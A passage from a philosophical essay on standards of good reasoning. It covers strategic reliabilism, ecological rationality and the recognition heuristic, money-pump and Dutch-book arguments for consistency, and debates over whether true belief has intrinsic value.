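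Bishop's claim is plausible for single beliefs, since nobody can knowingly accept a false one, but not for strategies. People happily rely on first impressions, knowing that some will be wrong, because they can't tell in advance which ones. So an attraction to truth would not stop a pragmatist from recommending quick and inaccurate strategies. But it would hinder the hopeful strategy, at least for a woman who knows she is using it only to feel better.

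Bishop and Trout have a better pragmatic argument that doesn't depend on our attachment to truth. People value such different things that it is hard to say in general which ways of thinking will be useful, but much easier to say which are reliable. For example, a simple method based on Bayes' theorem is the most reliable way to work out what a medical test result means. It probably isn't the most useful method for every person, but we can recommend it to everyone.

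Suppose that one person in 20 would gain 10 units of benefit from advice tailored to her own values, and that everyone has to give up 1 unit to find out whether they are an exception. People would then gain 0.5 on average from tailoring and lose 1, so they would do better with the general advice. If one person in five were an exception, the average gain would be 2, and tailoring would be worthwhile. The argument therefore depends on how often reliable reasoning and useful reasoning differ, and Bishop and Trout's article contains no figures on this.

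### Fitting the strategy to the environment

Gigerenzer, Todd and their colleagues developed the idea of ecological rationality, which rejects the assumption that one set of rules, such as logic or probability theory, suits every task. According to Schurz and Hertwig (2019) in *Cognitive Success*, researchers in this tradition ask in which environments a simple strategy is more accurate than rivals that need more information and calculation. Whether a heuristic, or mental shortcut, is good then depends on the environment. Using less information can even make people more accurate, as Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) emphasized in *Homo Heuristicus*.

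This research matters for reliabilists too. In *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, Dusi argued that no existing version of reliabilism can account for reasoning that is reliable in some environments and unreliable in others. Strategic reliabilism seems to avoid much of this criticism, because Bishop and Trout score a strategy for a particular person in a particular environment. But they also value robustness, and a shortcut that works very well in one environment may be useless in others.

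The simplest of these shortcuts is the recognition heuristic, which Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) defined and tested in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. If you have heard of one of two things and not the other, you infer that the one you have heard of ranks higher on whatever you are comparing, such as size or wealth. The heuristic works for city size because large cities appear in the news more often, so people are more likely to have heard of them. It fails when recognition is unrelated to what you are comparing.

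Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did all the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. This sample is tiny. In a larger study they cite, 50 Turkish students who knew little about English soccer predicted 63% of cup results correctly, and so did almost as well as 54 British students, who predicted 66%.

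### Three sisters and 100 cities

To explain how ignorance can help, Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagined three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. Each question names two cities and asks which is larger. The youngest sister recognizes none of them, the middle one recognizes 50 from her parents' parties, and the eldest has studied and recognizes all 100. When the middle sister recognizes only one city in a pair, that city is the larger one 80% of the time. When she or the eldest recognizes both, she uses what she knows about them and is right 60% of the time. When a sister recognizes neither, she guesses.

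If a person recognizes *n* cities out of *N*, there are *n*(*N* − *n*) pairs in which she recognizes exactly one, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in which she recognizes both, and (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)/2 in which she recognizes neither. With α as the chance that recognition is right and β as the chance that further knowledge is right, her expected score is

[*n*(*N* − *n*) × α + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × β + (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)/2 × ½] ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)/2]

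The middle sister's result is:

| Cities she recognizes in the pair | Pairs | Chance of a right answer | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,225 | 60% | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 50% | 612.5 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 67.6% | 3,347.5 |

The eldest can never use recognition, so she gets 60% right. The youngest gets 50%. Under these assumptions, someone who recognizes 60 cities gets the best possible score, 68.1%, and anyone who recognizes between 20 and 99 beats the eldest.

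This is consistent with Loewer's proof that free information cannot make a coherent person's decision worse on average by her own estimates. The eldest's extra knowledge does harm only because she uses it in place of a better clue, which she lost when she learned the other names. If she remembered which 50 cities she had heard of before she began to study, she could choose those cities in the 2,500 mixed pairs and use her knowledge in the rest. She would then get 2,000 + 735 + 735 = 3,470 right answers, or 70.1%.

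Less knowledge gives better results in this model whenever α is greater than β. Pachur, in *Recognition-based inference*, noted that this assumes α and β stay the same however many things a person recognizes. Goldstein and Gigerenzer relaxed the assumption in a computer simulation. Their program learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with the ones American students knew best. When it also knew whether each city had hosted an exposition and whether it had a major-league soccer team, it did worse after learning all 83 names than after learning 23. When it knew nine facts about each city, the disadvantage almost disappeared.

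They also tested whether people really reason this way. When 22 Chicago students recognized only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average. However, Oppenheimer (2003) pointed out that most people who recognize Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so they may be relying on that knowledge and not on recognition alone. His objection weakens the claim that people reason this way, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

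In all these examples, success means getting the right answer, so this form of ecological rationality keeps truth as the standard even though it challenges formal rules and the idea that more information is always better.

### Cognitive success

Schurz and Hertwig proposed a general measure for comparing ways of reasoning:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

Applicability is the share of the intended problems for which a method gives a prediction. Ecological validity is the method's average score on the predictions it gives. Each prediction earns the maximum possible score minus a loss that grows with the size of the error. If tomorrow's temperature could be anywhere from −20°C to 40°C, a perfect forecast could score 60, and one that is 5 degrees out would score 55.

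They applied this measure to four systems for reasoning with generalizations that have exceptions. Suppose we know that 95% of birds can fly and 95% have wings. The systems range from cautious to bold, and each makes the inferences of the one above it plus some of its own. In a simulation by Schurz and a colleague, using randomly generated environments, the results were:

| System | An inference it allows | Applicability | Ecological validity | Cognitive success |
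|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Birds that are male or not male can fly | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| P | Birds that have wings can fly | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.011 |
| Z | Male birds can fly | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| QC | Things that can't fly aren't birds | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.018 |

The safest system does worst because it yields almost no predictions, and the boldest makes too many mistakes. System Z does best, although it is much less accurate than O or P when it gives an answer.

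Schurz and Hertwig insisted that they measure cognitive success, not practical success such as making money. In *Cognitive success* they argued, as Schurz (2014) had, that cognitive success is useful for almost every practical purpose, because any decision requires a prediction of which action will turn out best. A vegetarian and a meat-eater disagree about whether to roast meat, but not about the right temperature for roasting it. Schurz and Hertwig allowed for exceptions such as placebos, where a false belief in a pill can make a patient better, but thought these were rare.

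They also thought they had avoided Stich's worry about interpretation functions, because their measure concerns only predictions of observable, measurable events. This is convincing for a published weather forecast, whose number we can compare with a thermometer reading, but less so for an unexpressed belief, because we still need a way to decide which brain state is the prediction that it will rain.

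Schurz and Hertwig recognized that no single method works best in every environment. Schurz had argued that changing environments create a dilemma for ecological rationality. A shortcut that works well in one place may fail in the next, and its user has to notice the change. One remedy is to choose between methods, or combine them, based on how well they have done so far. Schurz and Hertwig report that, in a test on 1,514 Australian football matches, a method that weighted people's predictions by their past success had a cognitive success of 0.579, compared with 0.554 for the best of 1,071 human forecasters.

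That forecaster had predicted only 39% of the matches, with an ecological validity of 0.64. Multiplying these figures gives 0.25, not the published 0.554. The published figure fits a rule that also adds half a point for every match the forecaster skipped (0.25 + 0.61 × 0.5 = 0.555). The weighted method scores higher under both rules, but its lead is huge under multiplication and small under the half-point rule. How much a missing prediction should count depends on what the predictions are for. A gambler who can pick his matches loses nothing when a forecaster has no opinion, but a missing forecast is a problem for a newspaper that has to print one for every match.

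The choice of loss function raises a similar problem, as the rats that avoided harmless foods show. Suppose a rat has fallen ill after eating 11 foods, one of which is poisonous. If each correct judgment earns one point, avoiding all the foods scores 1 out of 11 (0.09) and eating them all scores 10 out of 11 (0.91). If instead the penalty is 100 for eating the poison and 1 for missing a harmless food, avoiding them all is better, with a total penalty of 10 compared with 100 for eating them all.

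Schurz and Hertwig can allow for this, because they count choosing the action with the highest expected payoff as a prediction task too. In one tournament they report, computer strategies sampled gambles before choosing between them, and success depended on the expected value of the gambles they chose. After five draws from each gamble, a rule that ignored probabilities and picked the gamble with the highest average outcome scored 93.1%, while a rule that estimated expected values scored 94.0%. After 50 draws, the first rule scored 93.7% and the second 99.3%.

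But to measure success by payoffs, we need to know what each outcome is worth, which depends on the reasoner's goals. Schurz and Hertwig expected robust results to survive most changes in scoring, and their four systems did keep the same order under four different scoring rules. The order of the rat's two strategies, however, changes with the scoring. When mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other, we can't say which strategy is more successful until we know how much each mistake matters to the reasoner.

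## Logic, probability and expected utility as one standard for everyone

Defenders of the formal standard judge a person's reasoning only by whether her beliefs and choices fit together, so they don't need to know what she wants, whether her beliefs match the facts, or how much each mistake matters to her. Edward Stein examined this view in *Without Good Reason*, calling it the standard picture of rationality. In *Reason and Rationality* (1999), Samuels, Stich and Faucher describe it as the view that the right norms for reasoning come from formal theories such as logic, probability theory and decision theory.

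Defenders of this standard don't claim that people always reason this way. In his textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that by comparing our thinking with the formal theories, we can learn to think more rationally, meaning "in a way that helps us achieve our goals".

### What the rules require

The coherence norms require a person's beliefs and choices to be consistent with one another. Logic rules out believing claims that cannot all be true. Probability theory requires her to give every claim a probability between 0 and 1, and a certain claim a probability of 1. The probability that one of two incompatible things will happen must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. The conjunction rule, which most students broke in the Linda problem, follows from these requirements.

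Expected utility theory adds rules about preferences. A person must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not run in a circle. When choosing between two options, she must ignore any circumstances in which both would give her the same result (the independence axiom). If she obeys these rules and a technical one about very small probabilities, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Many systems that learn people's preferences rely on a version of this model.

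Utilities can represent whatever a person wants. A miser and a woman who gives away everything she earns can both obey the rules, and so can the poisoner discussed earlier. This is why defenders think the standard is fair to everyone. Veritists have to persuade people to want the truth, but nobody has to adopt a new goal to be consistent, so on this view inconsistent people fail by their own standards.

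### The money pump

The best-known argument for this claim concerns circular preferences. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each improvement is worth more than 1 to her. She has A, and a trader offers her three swaps at a price of 1 each.

| Swap | Why she accepts | Cup she now has | Total paid |
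|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | She prefers C to A | C | 1 |
| C for B | She prefers B to C | B | 2 |
| B for A | She prefers A to B | A | 3 |

She has the cup she started with and is 3 poorer, and the trader can begin again. The argument goes back to a 1955 example by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* points out that one payment is enough, since the trader could make the first two swaps for free and charge only for the last.

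She might escape by thinking ahead. She knows that if she holds B, she will pay to swap it for A. Accepting B would therefore leave her with A and 3 poorer, and she would rather stop at C, having paid 1. So she accepts the first swap and refuses the second.

*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that defeats this defense because the trader is persistent. Suppose he makes exactly three offers, whatever she does, and each time offers the cup she prefers to the one she has. She will accept the last offer because nothing comes after it. If she accepts only that one, she ends with C. If she accepts two, she ends with B, which she prefers to C even at the extra cost, and if she accepts all three, she ends with A, which she prefers to B. So she accepts all three and is again 3 poorer, although she foresaw everything correctly.

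She would do better to refuse every offer, but when the last one comes she will want C more than A. She would be safe if she could stick to a plan of refusing. Money-pump arguments usually exclude this by assuming that what it is rational to do now depends only on the options still open. An online forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, called this assumption very restrictive. The objection is reasonable, since people do sometimes keep resolutions, but to keep hers she would have to turn down a swap she would prefer to make.

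*Money-Pump Arguments* defends every axiom of expected utility theory in a similar way, including independence.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The parallel argument for probabilities treats them as prices. If a woman thinks something is 4% likely, she should be willing to buy or sell, for $4, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Suppose she thinks it 4% likely that Linda is a bank teller and 5% likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on the feminist bank teller for $5 and buys a ticket on the bank teller from her for $4. Her ticket pays only if the bookmaker's does, so she loses at least $1 whatever is true of Linda.

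| What Linda is | She collects | She pays out | Her result, with the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | $100 | $100 | −$1 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | $100 | −$101 |
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$1 |

She thought both prices fair, but she loses money whatever is true of Linda. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the rules, because any set of bets at that person's prices breaks even on average according to those probabilities. Bets that lost in every case could not break even on average.

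### Do abler people give the standard answer?

Neither argument shows that psychologists applied the right rule in their experiments. A student who gives an unexpected answer may have made a slip, lacked the mental capacity for the problem, or read the question differently. The student may also be right, because the psychologist applied the wrong rule. Stanovich and West (2001), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, tried to choose among these explanations by looking at who gives which answer.

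David Funder, who commented on the article, compared the idea to checking an exam's answer key. The professor's answer to a question is probably right if the students who do best on the other questions tend to give it, and probably wrong if they tend to give a different one.

Stanovich and West gave university students a series of reasoning tasks and compared the results with the students' total scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test used here as a measure of cognitive ability. In the table, a correlation of 0 means that ability and performance are unrelated, and 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly.

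| What the task required | About 180 students | About 530 students |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows, when the logic conflicts with common knowledge | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Solving a card puzzle | 0.39 | |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Giving more weight to statistics than to a vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judging from figures whether two things are related | | 0.24 |
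| Testing an idea without changing several things at once | | 0.22 |
| Not blaming a decision more because a better result is easy to imagine | | 0.21 |
| Judging a decision apart from how it turned out | | 0.17 |

For the last three tasks, Stanovich and West measured error, so the correlations with SAT scores are negative. When they combined the seven tasks given to the larger group, the correlation was 0.55, so SAT scores account for about 30% of the variation in performance.

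In the card puzzle, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Students see A, D, 3 and 7, and must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 3. Only 17 of 214 students solved a version about travel destinations, and their average SAT score was 1,270, compared with 1,187 for the rest. When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 21, 143 of 215 students chose correctly, and the difference in ability was much smaller.

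The Linda problem gave a similar result. Of 150 students, 121 broke the conjunction rule, and they scored 82 points lower on average than the 29 who didn't. The difference mostly disappeared when the question was about numbers of people.

Stanovich and West concluded that careless slips could not explain most errors, because students who did badly on one task tended to do badly on others. Limited capacity could not explain all the errors either, since some students with below-average scores gave the standard answers. Stanovich and West also relied on Slovic and Tversky's assumption that people accept a sound principle more readily the better they understand it. If that is true, the answers that more able students favor are probably the right ones. However, people don't always change their answers when someone explains a rule to them.

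The evidence for the norm is weaker than this makes it sound. Even among students in the top quarter for ability, 56% broke the conjunction rule, so Stanovich and West can say only that the ablest students broke it less often than the others. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the usual correlations between intelligence and good reasoning at about 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligent people can still reason badly. It is also unclear whether tests of intelligence and tests of rationality are independent. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, asked whether tests of rationality measure anything beyond the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If they don't, the correlation mainly shows that people who are good at one sort of abstract puzzle are good at another.

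### Where the pattern fails

On some tasks, more able students were no more likely to give the standard answer. Ability had almost no connection with overconfidence or with the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their opinions.

On two well-known problems the pattern was reversed. In the first, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students were asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. Those who answered more than 90% had higher ability than those who answered less than 10%. In the second, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Bayes' theorem gives a 41% chance that the cab was blue, but students who said more than 70% had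 higher ability than those who gave lower answers.

Stanovich and West took such results as a sign that psychologists may have applied the wrong norm. This is reasonable for the cab problem, because the mix of cabs in the whole city may differ from the mix on that street at night, but not for the disease problem, which says that the person was chosen at random. Of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and test positive, and 4,995 healthy people also test positive. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 100 ÷ 5,095, or about 2%, regardless of how clever the people who disagree are. Samuels and colleagues report that when researchers put a similar question to staff and students at Harvard Medical School, 45% answered 95% and only 18% came close to 2%. The wording may partly explain this, since the pattern changed somewhat when Stanovich and West removed the phrase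 "false positive rate".

Baron defends the same norms, but he thought that agreement could not justify a norm, even agreement among experts or clever people. If you put two drops of water into a flask and then two more, you may find fewer than four drops, because some have merged. We take this to show that arithmetic applies to things that stay separate, not that it is false. Baron thought that expected utility theory has the same kind of support, because its rules follow once we divide a decision into the acts we can choose, the states of the world we can't control, and the outcomes we care about.

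This is a better defense than counting who agrees. But the drops example also helps the pluralist, because someone has to decide whether a real situation is the kind the rules describe.

### Exploiters and consistent delusions

Pluralists can reply that a money pump needs an exploiter. Few people ever meet a trader who knows their preferences and has the patience to profit from them. If the chance of meeting one is 1 in 1,000 and he would take 3, the expected loss is 0.003, which is less than the value of the minute it would take to sort out one's preferences. Johan Gustafsson has argued that the lost money is only a dramatic illustration of a fault in the preferences themselves. He has a point, because even without a trader, if all three cups are on the table, the woman will prefer another cup to whichever one she takes. But how much this matters depends on how much she cares about sugar.

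Peter Ayton, another commentator on Stanovich and West's article, pointed out that honeybees also break the rules when choosing between flowers. Comparing flowers directly may take less processing than giving each one a fixed value, and bees have managed well for millions of years. So a strategy can break a rule and still serve its user, although people might do better by following the rule.

Consistent beliefs can also be wildly wrong. Suppose a man is 90% sure that his lottery ticket will win $100 and 10% sure that it won't. His probabilities are consistent, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him, but he will pay $90 for the ticket and almost certainly lose the money. The woman who broke the conjunction rule will probably lose only $1. Defenders can answer that they never claimed good reasoning was only a matter of consistency. But then consistency is at most one requirement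 among several, and breaking it may do less harm than being wrong.

John Broome raised a deeper problem, which affects the claim that the standard leaves everyone's goals alone. The woman with the sugar could say that having C after turning down A differs from having C after turning down B. If we count these as separate outcomes, her preferences no longer run in a circle. We can make any choices consistent by drawing finer distinctions, just as a taste for apt bets excused the woman who bet on Linda. Broome concluded that we also need principles about which differences it is reasonable to care about. Those principles restrict what people may want, so a standard that is completely neutral about goals can't condemn anyone's choices. Sometimes, though, the person can settle the matter herself by admitting that she doesn't care what she turned down.

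Perfect consistency is also beyond any finite mind. To check 100 beliefs by trying every combination of true and false, a computer would have to examine 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion cases a second. Quicker methods often work, but no known method is quick in every case. Stich's test considers only feasible strategies, and Baron similarly distinguishes the normative standard from advice on how people with limited time and ability should think. Stanovich and West added that few of the students they tested lacked the ability to solve most of the problems. Our limits excuse a person for not checking all her beliefs against each other, but they seem a weaker excuse for a bad bet on Linda.

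### A pragmatic argument after all?

The last reply is that defenders recommend consistency for its results. The money pump argument relies on people wanting to keep their money, and Baron wants us to think rationally because it helps us achieve our goals, which is also Stich's reason for caring about reasoning.

This seems right as an account of why anyone should follow the rules. Defenders could say instead that inconsistency is simply irrational, whatever its consequences, but then Stich can ask why we should want to be rational in that sense, just as he asked why we should want justified beliefs. If they appeal to results, the rules have authority only where following them brings good results, and we need experiments to find out how often it does.

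But Stich's account also requires consistency. His formula uses a number for what each outcome is worth to a person, and no numbers fit the preferences of the woman with the sugar. A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which would make A worth more than itself. The pragmatic account therefore cannot determine which strategy is best at getting her the right cup until she gives up one of her preferences. The formula also uses real chances, which obey the laws of probability, so Stich is closer to the standard picture here than his pluralism suggests.

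Still, we can use consistent probabilities and utilities to compare ways of thinking without requiring people to think consistently. Suppose that judging by resemblance leads a woman to break the conjunction rule once in every 100 judgments, and that each error costs her 10 cents. Checking a judgment would take a second, which is worth 1 cent to her. Her habit costs her an average of a tenth of a cent per judgment, and checking would cost ten times as much, so keeping the habit has the higher expected utility even though it breaks the conjunction rule.

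## Is truth worth having for its own sake?

The woman who judges by resemblance and never checks saves 90 cents for every mistake she makes, counting only money. But if she would pay more than 90 cents to be rid of a mistaken belief, even if it did her no other harm, she should check. So on the pragmatic account, how people should reason depends partly on whether they want true beliefs for their own sake. Goldman thought that people often do, and not merely for survival or practical success. Stich predicted that most of them would stop wanting this once they understood what truth is, but that leaves open whether they should.

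### An inherited notion

In his précis, Stich attributed our having this notion of truth and not another largely to "cultural and historical accident". In the next sentence, he concluded that, for most of us, there is nothing intrinsically desirable about having true beliefs. To get from the first claim to the second, he needs a principle such as this: a thing isn't worth wanting for its own sake if it is one of many similar things and only an accident led us to want it and not the others.

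This principle doesn't hold for much of what people value. A mother knows that she would have had a different child if she had conceived a month later, and that other children are just as deserving, but she doesn't love hers any less. A chess player knows that the rules could have made stalemate a win instead of a draw, but he still wants to win at chess rather than at the game with that rule.

But a man who thinks it wrong to put the forks on the right may stop caring when he learns that their place is only a custom. He cared because he took the rule to be more than that, whereas the mother never thought that hers was the best child available. So learning that something is an accident seems to undermine our attachment to it only if we were attached because we thought it wasn't one. Stich would have to show that people want true beliefs because they think our way of interpreting beliefs is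 special. Some philosophers may think it is special, but most people have never considered the matter.

Loewer compared truth with money to defend the usefulness of truth, but the comparison is less helpful on whether truth is worth having for its own sake. Money is valuable even though it depends on people's attitudes, but most people want it only for what it buys. Loewer also believed that truth has intrinsic value, but he argued mainly for its usefulness.

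Solomon thought Stich's rejection of truth sounded like "sour grapes", because he accepted experiments showing that people often fail to reach the truth and then argued that it wasn't worth reaching. This is unfair, since his argument would be just as good or bad if people reasoned perfectly. Her better objection was that Stich allowed scientists to aim to discover important truths, which she found inconsistent with the rest of the book. It isn't strictly inconsistent, since he said only that most people would lose interest in truth, and his account lets each person's values count. But if scientists can understand his argument and still want the truth, it is hard to see why others couldn't.

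### Whether Mary loves me

In *Caring About the Truth*, Miščević (1991) suggested why the rival interpretations don't trouble us. People usually care whether a belief is true because they care about its subject. For example, a man who wonders whether it is true that Mary loves him is interested in Mary, not in his own beliefs.

Miščević tested Stich's view on two biblical scholars. Suppose the name "Jonah" traces back to a man who never went near a great fish, and the adventures in the story really happened to someone called Samues. One scholar studies the first man and the other studies whoever had the adventures, but both write "Jonah". If we interpret names by their causal history, Stich's view seems to imply that we would see only the first scholar as seeking the truth. Miščević replied that we would see both as seeking the truth, but about different men. Similarly, he did not change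 his goal when he switched from speaking Croatian to speaking English.

He also imagined an inquirer who has no preferred interpretation of his sentences and picks whichever makes the most of them true. Given a page of false formulas in physics, this inquirer might do best to read them as statements about nineteenth-century German opera. If "dollars" means punches, "You have just got a million dollars" becomes true of a man in a fight. These readings would not satisfy anyone who wanted to understand physics or needed the money.

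This seems right, and it weakens Stich's argument considerably. We choose a subject first, and the interpretation comes with it. But it doesn't show that truth is worth having for its own sake. The man cares about Mary, and Miščević himself thinks we want true beliefs in general because they guide our actions, as a tourist wants an accurate map.

Miščević also argued that the view defeats itself. Suppose someone claims that truth has no value and people should not care about it. If the claim is true, he shouldn't care that it is. If it is false, he should care, and regret having made it. He might answer that he cares about the claim because its truth would have pleasant and liberating consequences. Miščević replied that in that case its truth matters after all.

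That reply shows only that one particular truth would be useful, and Stich never denied that truths can be useful. He can recommend his account because it will help people educate their children, without wanting it to be true for any other reason. A reader deciding whether to adopt it needs to know whether it would help, but this is Kornblith's point about toasters applied to a theory of reasoning, and it makes truth valuable only as a means.

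### Two lives that feel the same

In *True to Life* (2004), the philosopher Michael Lynch argued that truth is worth caring about for its own sake. As part of his case, he compares two lives with exactly the same experiences, one of them full of false beliefs. For example, your friends might like you in one life, while in the other they are actors who despise you and never let it show. Most of us would choose the life with real friends, and since both lives feel the same, we can't be choosing it because it is more pleasant.

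However, the lives differ in whether you have friends as well as in whether your beliefs about them are true. You may prefer the first life only for the friends, just as the man in Miščević's example wants Mary's love and not an accurate opinion about it. If the lives differed only in whether your grandmother's clock dated from 1790 or 1791, and you believed 1790 in both, you would probably not care which life you had.

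To find out whether we want the truth itself, we have to keep the facts the same and change only the belief. Suppose a widow's husband was unfaithful to her. The genie offers to tell her, and to adjust her mood so that she will be equally happy either way. No decision she makes will ever depend on what she learns. If she would still rather know, and not just because she hates the thought of having been fooled, then she values true belief for its own sake. Some people would probably accept this offer and others would refuse it. We can't use Lynch's pair of lives to find out how many would accept, because the two lives differ in both facts and beliefs.

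### Grains of sand and blades of grass

If truth is good in itself, every truth should be worth having, even the number of grains in a handful of sand, which hardly anyone wants to know. In *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, Wrenn (2017) used such cases to measure how good truth is. He called a truth pointless if believing it would have no value beyond any that comes from its being true. His examples include whether the number of blades of grass in his yard is prime, and the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas.

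One reply is that pointless truths are worth having but other things are worth more. Jonathan Kvanvig argued that we don't count blades of grass because our time is limited, and that a being with unlimited powers and no unmet needs would want to know everything. Lynch similarly thought that it would be good to believe every truth if we had to give up nothing to do so. The reply is appealing because a being who knows everything seems closer to perfection than one who knows everything except the pointless truths.

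Another reply is that truth has value only as the answer to a question. *Getting it Right*, for example, holds that epistemic value depends on the goals of inquiry, the practice of posing and answering questions. On this view, knowing about the sand has no value if nobody has asked about it. This fits ordinary life well, but it makes the value of a truth depend on someone's curiosity, and Stich can agree that a curious person wants answers. It also leaves open whether asking a question is enough to make it worth answering.

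Nick Treanor objected that the argument miscounts truths because it confuses the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of the truth it expresses. "This handful contains 10,000 grains" is about as long as "All bodies attract one another", but we learn much less about the world from it. Counting sentences also gives odd results. Anyone who learns that there are 10,000 grains can infer that there are more than one, more than two, and so on up to more than 9,999. If each of these counted as a separate gain, we would learn more from counting a handful of sand than from reading most books. So someone who thinks that more truth is better can deny that a long list of trivial facts contains much truth.

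### What a pointless truth is worth

Wrenn accepted that we might sometimes have better things to do than learn the truth. Stich's example of the crashing plane shows that truth is not always best overall, but something can be good in itself and still matter less than survival. Wrenn therefore asked how much we ought to give up for a truth when nothing else depends on it.

Someone who would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* is making a mistake about what matters, assuming that beauty is good in itself. But someone who won't put up with three seconds of mild discomfort to learn the ratio of Smiths to Joneses isn't making a mistake, and neither is someone who would put up with three minutes of it. Wrenn concluded that we are never obliged to make any sacrifice for a pointless truth, so truth is at best the least of all intrinsic goods.

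Wrenn then argued that truth is not an intrinsic good at all. Suppose each pointless truth is worth a small amount *v*, and avoiding a ten-minute headache is worth *h*. Anyone who could learn more than *h* ÷ *v* such truths by putting up with the headache ought to do so, however small *v* is. Wrenn thought nobody would be wrong to refuse the headache, even for a billion truths, and that the best explanation is that *v* is zero.

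The conclusion does not follow if each new truth adds less value than the one before. If the first were worth 1, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, the total would never exceed 2. No number of truths would then outweigh a headache that was worth 3 to avoid. Wrenn set this possibility aside because a thing's intrinsic value should depend only on the thing itself, not on how many others we have. Treanor's point that a billion facts about lawns may contain very little truth is harder to set aside. If the reward for enduring a headache were instead a complete account of the geology of a planet nobody will ever visit, it would be less obvious that refusing was no mistake.

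Wrenn also had to explain why the being who knows everything seems better than the one who lacks only the pointless truths. He suggested that caring about truth for its own sake may be good for us, for example because research without an obvious use often leads to useful inventions. Or we may like truth because we associate it with success, as we come to like a product advertised beside pleasant pictures. Or belief may aim at truth as chess aims at checkmate, and checkmate seems valuable only while we are playing. He admitted that the association story was a conjecture. A similar story could explain why we love beauty, his example of something that might be good in itself, so these explanations don't weaken the case for truth alone.

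Wrenn did not say that people should care less about truth, and he thought it might be right to care about it for its own sake even if it has no intrinsic value. So if a woman would pay to be rid of a harmless error, Stich's test must still count that preference, whether or not Wrenn is right that truth in itself is neutral. Perrine (2024), in a review of Wrenn's later book *The True and the Good*, described the book's opening puzzle. We fund research and criticize public figures who are indifferent to the truth, so we seem to think true beliefs are valuable. Wrenn's answer is what he calls a virtue theory, which explains the value of truth by the good character of people who care about it.

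Allan Hazlett's doubts in *A Luxury of the Understanding* (2013) also don't depend on Stich's claims about interpretation. Hazlett argued that having true beliefs is not in general better for people than having false ones. He drew on psychological research about people who think too well of themselves, and on friends' tendency to judge each other more kindly than the evidence warrants. He thought such errors could be part of a good life. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a good life requires accurate beliefs about everything. Someone who thinks only that truth is one good among others can answer, as Wrenn did about the plane, that the benefits of a flattering belief may outweigh the loss of truth. For example, a man may be better off overestimating his wife's singing but still lack something a more accurate listener has.

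### Evidence without a goal

In 2003, Thomas Kelly defended ordinary reasoning in a way that doesn't require truth to be valuable. By epistemic rationality he meant believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. Instrumental rationality means taking the means to one's ends. Some philosophers think epistemic rationality is a kind of instrumental rationality in which the end is to have true beliefs. *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013) summarizes Kelly's objection that someone may lack that end, or have more important ones, and still be epistemically rational in believing what the evidence supports.

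One of his examples is a film that you haven't seen and whose ending you don't want to know. If somebody tells you the ending, you have strong evidence about it and ought to believe it, even though the belief serves none of your goals and you wanted to avoid having it. The same goes for the grains of sand. You may not care how many there are, but if a reliable counting machine displays 8,412, it would be irrational to believe that there are 6,000. On this view, trivial truths are no problem, because evidence gives us reasons to believe one answer over another, not reasons to ask the question.

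Instrumentalists can reply that we do have a general goal in such cases. We want minds that respond to evidence, because we rarely know in advance which facts we will need. Forming a belief about the film's ending is then a minor drawback of a useful habit. But McGrath's seatbelt example raises a problem for this reply, since the usefulness of a habit doesn't explain why evidence gives us a strong reason in the particular case.

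Other instrumentalists appeal to the goals of the groups we belong to. We rely on one another for information, so a community has an interest in its members believing what the evidence supports, even when a particular member doesn't care. This handles the film example, since your lack of interest no longer matters. But a group can also want its members to believe something false. On this view, a sect that depends on a false prophecy would seem to give its members a reason to ignore the evidence against the prophecy, unless some larger group's goals take priority.

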